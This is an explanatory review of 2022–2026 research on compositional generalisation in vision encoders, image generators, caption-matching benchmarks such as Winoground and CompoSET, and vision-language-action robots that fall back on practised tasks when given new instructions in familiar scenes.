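The 2025 theorem shows that linear structure can be enough to generalise. In February 2026, the same three researchers asked what structure is unavoidable. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* keeps the encoder fixed and trains a linear classifier on its vectors. It sets three requirements:

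- **Divisibility:** the classifier has a region of the vector space for every combination of values.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifier is right on all of them.
- **Stability:** training on a different permitted set gives the same probabilities for each concept.

By the theorem, an encoder can meet these requirements only if its vectors are linearly factored and the directions for different concepts are perpendicular (orthogonal). The theorem covers concepts with two values each and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. With m concepts, the permitted sets are either all sets of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the grid, or all sets made of one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single concept.

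The earlier example shows why linear structure alone is not enough. Its vectors are linearly factored, but the directions for changing colour, (1, 0), and shape, (1, 1), are not perpendicular. On data that a straight line can separate, gradient descent tends towards the line with the widest gap on either side. After training on the red ball, the blue ball and the blue cube, that line correctly puts the red cube on the red side. After training on the red ball, the red cube and the blue ball, the line is at a first coordinate of 1.5. The blue cube's first coordinate is 2, so the classifier calls it red. The method in the 2025 proof would find a line that works for all four combinations, but ordinary training does not.

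If changing shape added (0, 1) instead, both training sets would give the same line and both classifiers would be right. The proof generalises this. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set, so it must lie on the edge of the gap. Stability means that all these training sets give the same boundary, so all red things get one colour score and all blue things get another. Going from blue to red is therefore always the same step straight across the gap. Changing the shape does not affect the colour score, so the shape step is parallel to the colour boundary and at right angles to the colour step.

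The paper also proves the converse for concepts with two values, that vectors with this structure generalise from the permitted sets. It shows that the vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has.

The results from pretrained models are consistent with the theory but far from the ideal. Across CLIP, SigLIP (a similar dual encoder) and DINO models, R² was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. When the team trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones, encoders with a higher R² did better on all three datasets. The models also differ in size and training data, so this correlation does not establish that greater linearity causes better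 generalisation.

The necessity proof does not cover concepts with many values, though the measurements include them. The stability requirement is so strict that an encoder would fail it by giving the right answer for every combination but with slightly lower confidence for some. The theory assumes that developers retrain only the classifier, but in practice they train the encoder too, usually once and on one dataset. The theorem also does not address binding, because a list of concepts such as "red, blue, ball, cube" does not record which object is red. Tests that swap words in a caption do measure binding.

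### From naming properties to answering questions

These experiments differ considerably from instruction-following. The classifiers process one object at a time and always perform the same task, naming its two properties. A vision-language model receives the image and the request separately, so it does not have to disentangle them, but it must use the image in the way the request requires. Its language model is also far more flexible than a linear classifier and could use vectors that are not neatly arranged.

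In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) came closer by asking questions about scenes with several objects. In one of their three simulated worlds, each object had one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. They reserved a fifth of the combinations for testing and trained on progressively smaller subsets of the rest, always with 40,000 images. A transformer answered the questions using vectors from DINOv2. As the subsets shrank, its accuracy on scenes of new objects fell from 85.4% to 70.3% and then 55.4%, while its accuracy on familiar objects rose.

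Better vision would solve only part of this. When Kapl and colleagues gave the answering model a list of each object's true properties instead of an image, it was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but still got notably worse on new ones as training became less varied. An encoder that produces one vector per object improved a small answering model's score by 5.6 to 12.3 points in this world. With a larger answering model, the effect ranged from a 2.9-point loss to a 3.0-point gain.

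Models can also succeed on combinations held out of training. *Getting to the Point* (2026) fine-tuned large vision-language models to count objects and held out some pairings of shape and colour. Models that gave the count directly still scored 93.9% to 99.7%, and models that first pointed to each object scored 99.6% to 100%. However, the models may well have seen the held-out pairings, such as magenta squares, in pretraining, so this result does not contradict the experiments that train models from scratch.

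### Image generators

Image generators have the reverse task of producing a picture from given concepts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on simple coloured shapes. With the total number of images fixed, covering more combinations consistently raised accuracy on new ones, while adding images per combination gave no consistent gain. In runs with about 15,000 images, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Two combinations per value were therefore far too few for a model that also had to learn its own internal vectors.

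The coverage needed depends on the concepts. The table shows how often the generator got one of the two properties right on new combinations. Every combination had the same number of images, so runs with more coverage also had more images.

| Pair of concepts | Property scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
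| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Shape and count was the only pair where neither property improved. Most of its images contained touching objects, which the automatic scoring merged into one.

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a 10 × 10 version of the grid for scenes that mostly contained several objects. Accuracy on new combinations again fell as they held out more of the grid. Here, however, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images helped, although it did not close the gap. Giving each of two objects the right colour was easiest, and combining a colour with a spatial relation was hardest. Wrong colours were usually similar to the right one and wrong counts were usually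 off by one, but wrong positions were scattered. When asked to draw two kinds of object that had never appeared together, the model often drew only one.

In both sets of main experiments, the models received each property as a number or a code instead of a written prompt. Their failures therefore come from combining concepts rather than from misunderstanding language.

### Choosing which instructions to demonstrate

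Coverage also matters when a model has to act on an instruction. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and included every object, container and button in training. Success on new tasks rose from 0.83% after training on 4 tasks to 23.93% after 8 and 82.29% after 16.

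Sixteen tasks are enough to include every pair of choices exactly once, such as each object with each container. Training on a set designed this way gave 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, almost the same as the 78.6% overall success after training on all 64. Success also tended to be higher on new tasks that shared more pairs with the training tasks. Developers may therefore not need to cover every full combination if they cover the smaller combinations that determine what to do, although Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks will require covering more than pairs.

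Training on the same share of combinations does not always give the same result. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with each object in three of five regions. The robot succeeded 44% of the time on pairings of object and region it had seen in training and 0% on new ones, where it no longer reliably reached for the object it was told to pick.

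Wang and colleagues found that a robot trained on few tasks succeeded on 0.4% of new ones, and that fine-tuning it with a single demonstration per task raised this to 54.7%. Because one demonstration is very little from which to learn a movement, they conclude that the robot already had most of the necessary skills but could not select the right ones when the instruction combined them in a new way.

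## Matching images and captions that differ by one swap

A picture of a red tin next to a blue bottle contains the same colours and objects as a picture of a blue tin next to a red bottle. Telling the two pictures apart requires binding, which means representing which property or role belongs to which object. The linearly factored vectors described above do not provide binding by themselves.

In most tests of binding, dual encoders such as CLIP match images with captions. Following instructions is a different task, but a request to pick up the red tin also depends on linking "red" to the right object.

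### Early tests and what confounded them

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave models two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". For this test, *Winoground*, four experts wrote 400 items and searched a photo library for matching pictures. A model gets credit for an item only if it matches every image and every caption correctly. Crowdworkers scored 85.5%, the best model 14.5% and CLIP 8.0%. Random guessing would score 16.7%. When both pictures came from the same photo series, with similar people and backgrounds, most models scored 0%.

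Binding was only part of the difficulty. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that some items need common sense and others depend on details that are tiny or out of focus. Some do not test composition, because the swapped words belong to a fixed phrase such as "banana split". Only 171 of the 400 items have none of these complications, but the models did badly on those too.

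*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO. In its main tasks, the model sees one image and chooses between two captions, such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". Guessing gives 50%. On properties like these, CLIP scored 62% and a model called BLIP scored 88%. On relations, such as which object is behind the other, most models scored near or below 50%.

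Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. A dual encoder learns to pick out each image's caption from a batch that includes captions for other images, and it can usually do this without using word order. When the team shuffled the words in every caption of two standard retrieval tests, most models lost little accuracy. To address this, the team added captions with rearranged words and closely similar photographs to the training batches.

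Some of ARO's wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", are implausible whatever the image shows, so a model can reject them from the text alone. SugarCrepe (2023) reduces this problem by using more fluent wrong captions and human filtering. But Delisle and Perona (2026) point out in *CompoSET* that tests of this kind never change the image, so they cannot show whether a model's image vectors distinguish the two scenes.

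### One edit per pair

Each of CompoSET's 1,776 items has a base image, a copy that differs by one edit, and a separate caption for each image. The items come from 80 scenes, with about 22 edits per scene. Some edits change one thing, such as turning a red tin blue. Others swap a property, a position or a role between two objects or people.

An edit changes about 8% of the pixels on average, whereas the two images in a Winoground item differ in about 97% of theirs. This makes it much harder for a model to pass by recognising a different setting or style. The scenes are more crowded, with about 21 detected objects per image, not counting people, compared with 5 in Winoground. Captions come in three lengths, from a short phrase such as "a red metal tin" to a description of the whole scene.

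Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scene descriptions and captions, and a Gemini image model generated and edited the images. One researcher reviewed every edit and discarded 22%. A later audit of 300 pairs found unintended changes in two. No second reviewer independently checked all the edits, so it is unknown how often two reviewers would have disagreed.

### The group score and its chance level

CompoSET uses the same all-or-nothing score as Winoground, called the group score. Suppose a dual encoder produces these similarities:

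| | "A red tin next to a blue bottle" | "A blue tin next to a red bottle" |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the red tin | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image with the blue tin | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Both images score higher with their own caption than with the other one. The first caption also scores higher with its own image (0.31) than with the other (0.28). But the second caption scores 0.30 with the wrong image and 0.29 with the right one, so the encoder fails the item and gets no partial credit.

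With a and d for the two matching similarities, and b and c for the two mismatched ones, an item passes when

min(a, d) > max(b, c)

In the example, the smaller matching score is 0.29 and the larger mismatched score is 0.30.

Four random scores can fall in 4! = 24 equally likely orders. The item passes when the two matching scores are the highest, which happens in 2 × 2 = 4 of those orders, so the chance level is 1 in 6. Choosing the right captions for both images has a 1 in 4 chance of success, and so does choosing the right images for both captions. The chance of doing both is higher than the product, 1 in 16, because both directions use the same four scores and so aren't independent.

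A model can also score below 1 in 6 without favouring wrong answers. Suppose each similarity score is the sum of one number for the image and one for the caption, so that some images score higher with every caption. Then the matching scores, a and d, always have the same total as the mismatched scores, b and c. The matching scores therefore can't both be higher than the mismatched ones, and the group score is 0.

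On an older test of prepositions called What's Up, Delisle and Perona found that CLIP favoured "on" whatever the image showed. It chose the right caption for 92% of images when the right word was "on", but for only 22% when it was "under". Its accuracy across the two words averaged 57%, but its group score was 3.9%.

### How the dual encoders did

All 22 dual encoders scored below chance on CompoSET. The best, a version of SigLIP-2, scored 13.9% (95% confidence interval 12.4% to 15.5%, accounting for the many items that share a scene). The same model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier test that also uses the group score but has less closely matched images.

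Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress in dual encoders comes from flaws in earlier tests. The comparison supports this but does not isolate the cause, because CompoSET's scenes are also more crowded. All 22 encoders also scored below chance on Winoground, even though its images are loosely matched.

The table shows five of the encoders. Chance is 50% for SugarCrepe and 16.7% for the other columns, which are CompoSET group scores.

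| Encoder | SugarCrepe | CompoSET, all edits | One colour changed | Two colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 78.6% | 4.4% | 20.4% | 2.2% |
| NegCLIP B/32 | 83.4% | 7.0% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| CLoVe B/32 | 84.9% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 2.3% |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M | 84.3% | 13.9% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| DreamLIP B/16 | 81.5% | 13.7% | 52.4% | 18.6% |

The colour columns give the clearest evidence about binding. When one object changes colour, an encoder can pass by detecting the new colour in the image and caption. When two objects swap colours, both colours are present throughout, and the only change is which object has which colour. Every encoder scored above chance on colour changes, but 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less on swaps. Materials showed the same gap with lower scores, up to 16.4% for changes and 4.3% for swaps.

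The very low swap scores alone do not establish that models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, as Delisle and Perona conclude. The two images in a pair have almost identical vectors, so a slight tendency to score one image or caption higher would be enough to make a model fail most items.

Training on altered captions did little to improve binding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP with rearranged captions, and CLoVe was also trained on deliberately wrong captions. CLoVe had the highest SugarCrepe score of all 22 encoders but scored only 5.5% on CompoSET.

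Delisle and Perona compare NegCLIP unfavourably with a CLIP model that scored 7.8%, but that model differs from NegCLIP in design and training data. CLIP B/32 is the fairer comparison, and NegCLIP scored 2.6 points higher. Nearly half of that gain came from colour changes. The gain on colour swaps was one point, within the margin of error.

DreamLIP is a partial exception. Its developers had another model write a detailed caption for each training image, then trained the encoder to match the image with several short pieces of that caption. DreamLIP had by far the best scores on both colour changes and colour swaps. Its scores also stayed about the same as captions got longer, while most other encoders lost two or three points.

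Even so, the confidence interval for DreamLIP's 18.6% on colour swaps is 14.3% to 22.9%, which includes the chance level. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval was calculated as if the three caption lengths for each pair were independent evidence. DreamLIP scored only 3.0% on material swaps, so anything it learned about colours did not carry over to materials.

### Where the binding gets lost

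A low matching score could mean that the vectors do not record which colour belongs to which object, or that the image and caption vectors both record it but in different ways. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested these possibilities on simulated scenes with two objects. They kept CLIP fixed and, for each kind of object, trained a linear classifier to predict that object's colour or other property from the vector for the whole scene. They tested the classifiers on pairings of object and property not seen in training.

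The classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time with image vectors and 99% to 100% with caption vectors. But when CLIP itself chose between the right caption and one with the properties swapped, it was right only 50% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The team compares the classifiers with random guessing among all the possible properties, which would be right 12% or 25% of the time, depending on the dataset. That baseline is too low, because a classifier that knew only which two colours were present could guess correctly half the time. Encoders that the team trained only to detect which properties were present give a better baseline. Classifiers using those encoders' vectors scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. On the same dataset, classifiers using CLIP's vectors scored 96% and 100%, so CLIP's vectors do contain information about binding, most clearly for images.

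CLIP's problem in these scenes is therefore mainly alignment. Diwan and colleagues had similarly concluded that a main difficulty in Winoground may be combining the image with the text.

Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's matching by applying one linear transformation to the caption vectors. They trained the transformation with swapped captions and evaluated it on ARO, SugarCrepe and a set of captioned photographs, but none of the encoders in the CompoSET study used it. Its gains may not extend to colour swaps, since NegCLIP also did better on SugarCrepe without clearly improving on them.

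This helps explain why a vision-language model might succeed where its image encoder appears to fail. Its language model processes the image patches and the request together, so it does not have to compare a finished summary of the image with a finished summary of the request.

### General-purpose models and answer position

Delisle and Perona also tested three general-purpose models on 200 of the pairs. Each model answered four questions per pair. In two, it chose which caption fit an image, and in the other two, it chose which image fit a caption. The table shows how often each model got both questions of each kind right, and how often it got all four right.

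| Model | Both captions right | Both images right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The order of the options strongly affected the answers. When choosing between images, Gemini was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Haiku favoured the second option. The researchers therefore asked every question twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

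The chance level of 1 in 6 does not apply to these models. They make four separate choices, which do not depend on a shared set of similarity scores. If each choice is an independent coin flip, the chance of getting all four right is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 6.3%

Asking each question twice complicates this, because Delisle and Perona do not explain how they turn the averaged answers into a pass. If a question counts only when both answers are right, eight independent guesses would all be right 1 time in 256, or 0.4%. A model that guessed once per question and kept its guess when the order changed would still pass 1 time in 16.

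The results do not fit a rule that counts a question as right after one correct answer out of two. That rule would raise the chance level to 32%, but it would also mean that Gemini got both images right for at least 53% of the pairs, and its score was 16%.

Haiku and Gemini therefore scored about twice the higher of the two plausible chance levels, even though their scores are below 1 in 6. The best dual encoder scored below the chance level for its own kind of test, although its 13.9% is close to Haiku's 13.0%. Sonnet's 42.5% is about three times the best dual encoder's score and nearly seven times 1 in 16. With 200 pairs, its margin of error is about 7 points either way. Sonnet also wrote the captions, which may have made them easier for it to interpret, although a person checked them.

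The scoring method can also understate a model's ability. For three open models, the researchers scored each match by the probability the model gave the caption after seeing the image. Qwen2-VL-7B chose both captions correctly for 36.5% of pairs but both images for only 0.5%. Some images make every caption more probable, so comparing a caption's probability across images is a poor way to tell which image fits.

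### Whether the group score understates ability

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do. They propose a score that compares the two possible ways of pairing everything up. With two images and two captions, an item passes when

a + d > b + c

In the earlier example, the scores for the right pairing add up to 0.60 and those for the wrong one to 0.58, so the encoder passes. Comparing sums cancels out any tendency to score one image or caption higher overall. Random scores pass half the time, because there are only two possible pairings.

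Zhu and colleagues also developed a training method, called Test-Time Matching, that uses these pairings without being given the answers:

1. The model pairs up the images and captions in every test item.
2. The method keeps the pairings with the largest margin over the alternative.
3. It trains the model on those pairings as if they were correct.
4. It repeats the process with a lower threshold each time, until it covers most or all of the test.

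The results on Winoground were:

| Model | Group score | Matching score | Matching score after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 16.7% | 50% | not applicable |
| CLIP B/16 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 10.3% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 13.0% | 69.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | not tested |

Much of the jump between the first two columns comes from the higher chance level. CLIP's 60% is only 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing, but that gap is too large to be luck on 400 items. CLIP's scores therefore contain some information about the right pairing, even though its group score is below chance. This agrees with what Koishigarina and colleagues found in CLIP's vectors.

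Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result to surpass human performance on Winoground. However, 91.4% is a matching score, while the human figure of 85.5% is a group score. Anyone who passes an item on the group score also passes it on the matching score, so the human matching score is at least 85.5% and could be higher than GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's group score was about 16 points below the human one.

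The matching score also helps the model by assuming that the two images and two captions pair off exactly, so a model can get a difficult pairing right by elimination. When the team withheld the grouping and had SigLIP B/16 match all the images with all the captions, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on another test, MMVP-VLM. Accuracy stayed at 88.0% on a test of swapped colours. Part of each drop is due to the model having to choose among far more captions.

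The extra training also improved results on tests with one image and several captions, in one case by a relative 85.7%. The two scores are identical on these tests, so the improvement there can't come from exploiting the new score. But the training adapts a model to a particular set of test items, and the team sometimes chose the starting threshold because it gave better results. The gains therefore measure what a model can learn from the test, rather than what it could do beforehand.

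Delisle and Perona do not report matching scores for CompoSET, but their figures set a lower limit. A pair that passes in either direction must also pass the matching score. The best SigLIP-2 model chose both captions correctly for 24.5% of items, both images for 29.6%, and all four for 13.9%. It therefore passed in at least one direction on

24.5 + 29.6 − 13.9 = 40.2%

of items. Random scores would do so on 33.3%. Its matching score must be at least 40.2%, which leaves open whether it is above the chance level of 50%. The model may well know more about these scenes than its group score suggests.

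The matching score is better for testing whether a model has any information about the right pairing, while the group score is better for judging whether that information is usable, for example when someone searches a photo collection for a red tin next to a blue bottle. The group score is also closer to instruction-following, where a user normally sends one image and one request, with no second pair for comparison.

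Neither study tested the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 (GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025), so Sonnet's 42.5% is not a good estimate of what the best current models can do.

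## Robots given a new instruction in a familiar scene

Caption tests check whether a model can connect words with the right object. A robot also has to act on that connection, and observers can see which object it reaches for. The robots in this section run on vision-language-action models, which output a short series of arm and gripper movements at a time. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images, and repeats the process until it finishes the task or runs out of time.

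Developers usually train such a model on a large collection of robot recordings and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they care about. Most of the results below concern OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and predicts movements directly. π0 has 3 billion and produces movements by gradually refining random noise. π0.5 is an improved version of π0 that was also trained on data from outside robotics.

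### What a high LIBERO score measures

LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks each:

- **LIBERO-Spatial:** every task has the same goal, and only the starting arrangement differs.
- **LIBERO-Object:** each task has its own target object and its own set of other objects around it.
- **LIBERO-Goal:** one scene serves for ten different goals.
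- **LIBERO-Long:** each task takes several steps.

Models learn from demonstrations of the tasks they are later tested on, in almost the same scenes, and the leading ones average success rates above 90%. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) left out the instruction to test how much of that success depends on it. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
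|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| | None | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| | None | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| | None | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did as well without an instruction as with one. LIBERO-Goal is the exception because all ten goals share one scene, so a robot can't tell from the scene which goal is wanted. A robot that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time.

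π0's large drop does not mean that it understands instructions better. An empty instruction is itself an unfamiliar input and could disrupt the movements. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, avoided this problem by training a model on LIBERO with the instructions hidden from the start. It averaged 71.4%, compared with 96.5% for the same design trained with instructions, and again it failed only on LIBERO-Goal (9.8%).

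Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, put a number on how much the instruction adds. For scenes s and tasks t, their scene entropy is

H = − Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t|s) · log₂ p(t|s)

This measure is 0 if every scene has only one task. LIBERO scores 0.88 bits. LIBERO-Goal contributes 0.83 of those bits, because it makes up a quarter of the benchmark and choosing among its ten equally likely goals takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. In the rest of LIBERO, the scene nearly always identifies the task, just as a receipt always meant transcription in the earlier example, so a model could score high there while ignoring the instruction completely.

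### New tasks in the old scenes

LIBERO-CF ("CF" for counterfactual), a benchmark by Fang and colleagues (February 2026), adds some of the missing pairings of scene and instruction. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns other tasks that are possible in them.

| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction involves |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | An object that was only part of the background in training |
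| CF-Object | 10 | A different object from the one in the training task |
| CF-Long | 10 | Several steps with new targets |
| CF-OOD | 15 | An object absent from the fine-tuning data |

CF-OOD goes beyond recombination, because its objects are new as well as the pairing.

The benchmark's grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. Its success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. A trial in which the robot touches the right bottle and then knocks it over counts towards grounding but not success. Fang and colleagues also calculated both rates for the scene's original training task. A gripper can touch the objects from both tasks in one trial, so the two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%.

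Each model attempted every task 50 times. The averages over the four suites were:

| Model | Touched new target | Completed new task | Touched old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. In most trials, then, it competently carried out a task that nobody had asked for. X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, has the highest average only because it completed 47.6% of the CF-Long tasks. It managed at most 4.4% on any other suite.

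In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it a scene shortcut when a robot arm is given a new instruction but still goes where the scene's original task would take it. OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller models, SmolVLA and TurboVLA, all did this in the paper's tests of swapped instructions.

Missing motor skills could explain some of the low success rates, since the LIBERO demonstrations never showed the robot picking up certain objects. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the old target object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing an object also leaves fewer wrong objects to touch, which may account for part of the rise in grounding. But the robots could clearly perform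 many of these tasks when the old target wasn't there to draw them away.

A physical robot arm also tended to repeat the task it had practised most instead of doing what it was told. For each scene, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and usually a single demonstration of each of two others. In one scene with three identical cups, the task with 20 demonstrations was to pick up the middle cup. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. In another scene, the most practised task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, the robot frequently added the banana.

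### A strong prior from vision

Fang and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For an action a, an observation o (what the cameras show) and an instruction l,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor is the prior from vision, meaning how likely each action is in this scene before the robot reads anything. The second measures how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose the prior gives the old task a probability of 0.95 and the new one 0.05, and the instruction fits the new task ten times better. The probability of the new task is then

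(0.05 · 10) / (0.05 · 10 + 0.95 · 1) ≈ 0.34

so the robot would still usually perform the old one.

Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so the formula describes the failure but does not explain it. A strong prior alone does not explain it either. An instruction to pick up the left cup is incompatible with picking up the middle one. If the model had learned this, the second factor would be close to 0 for the old task and would outweigh almost any prior. The model must therefore also have learned too little about which actions an instruction rules out.

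Lian and colleagues give a reason why training would fail to teach this. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the scene v is known, has an upper limit:

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the scene is known. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, this uncertainty is 0, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that a different instruction should lead to a different action. Fang and colleagues also suggest that the few dozen instruction tokens could get lost among hundreds or thousands of image tokens, but this cannot be the main cause, because the same models follow instructions well on LIBERO-Goal, where the imbalance is just as large.

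### What the instruction adds to the scene

In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested this account more directly in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They used cue-conflict experiments, which give a system two conflicting sources of information and check which one its response follows. They kept each LIBERO starting scene fixed and gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene. They also degraded the instruction in stages, down to random letters and an empty string.

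OpenVLA-OFT usually followed new instructions on LIBERO-Goal but rarely, if ever, did so on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Goal, it completed the newly instructed task in 97% of trials. This fell to 67% when 30% of the words were deleted, and to between 10% and 13% when the instruction was gibberish or empty. In those cases it performed one default task, such as turning on the stove. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%. A single version of the model trained on all four suites completed the instructed task in 98% of trials on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object, so the result does not depend on comparing separately trained models.

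π0.5 also scored 97% on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, however, it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the usual one in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction was affecting its behaviour, but often not usefully. Part of the 42% may come from what Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut, in which the arm goes to the place where the named object stood in training.

These results fit the idea that a model relies on language to the extent that language adds information the scene lacks. But the suites differ in other ways too, so Xie and Alanwar tried changing how much the scene revealed about the task. They fine-tuned a model on LIBERO-Goal with a small coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image, using one colour for each task, so that the scene alone identified the task. Even so, when the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot followed the instruction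 in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares.

Xie and Alanwar think the base model could already use the instruction, so it had no need to learn the colours. They ran the comparison only once, and the square was only an eighth of the image's width, so the model might have learned to rely on a more prominent cue. Still, the result rules out the simplest version of the theory, because it shows that a visual cue can predict the task perfectly throughout fine-tuning without becoming a shortcut.

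They also tested six vision-language models, which tended to make the opposite error. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a blurred image and a sentence that gave a range. If the errors from each source follow a bell curve, the best estimate gives the image the weight

w = σ_t² / (σ_v² + σ_t²)

where σ_t and σ_v are the typical errors when using only the text or only the image. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, as they should. But between 39% and 78% of their answers just repeated the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

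In a separate test with recoloured photographs, such as one of a purple banana, the models named the colour shown in 64% to 79% of undegraded images. They were slightly less likely to do so when the question used the word "banana" instead of "object".

Xie and Alanwar suggest that models rely most on whichever input best predicted the right output in training. That input is often the text in question answering, while in most robot demonstrations it is the scene.

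### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance (CAG), the remedy that Fang and colleagues propose, leaves the original model unchanged. It predicts the next movement twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the model's normal movement, and higher values strengthen the instruction's effect. Suppose the old target is on the right and the new one on the left. Without the instruction, the model would move the gripper 8 mm to the right. With it, the model would move 2 mm to the right, so the instruction shifts the movement in the correct direction but not far enough. With ω = 1.5, the result is

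8 + 1.5 · (2 − 8) = −1

and the gripper moves 1 mm to the left.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same model with the text removed, which needs no training, or from a second model trained without language. The table shows how often the robots completed each task on LIBERO-CF, with ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the other models.

| Model | Task | No guidance | Same model, text removed | Separate vision-only model |
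|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | New | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| | Old | 78.6% | 76.3% | 41.0% |
| π0 | New | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| | Old | 45.0% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | New | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| | Old | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| X-VLA | New | 13.8% | 19.5% | 17.1% |
| | Old | 39.3% | 42.6% | 31.1% |

CAG was better at stopping the old task than at getting the new one done. With the separate model, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 points less often but the new one only 8.5 points more often. Part of the reason, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, is that guidance cannot supply a skill the robot lacks. On the physical robot, CAG raised success by an average of 17.2 points. Each prediction took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the version with a separate model used nearly twice the memory.

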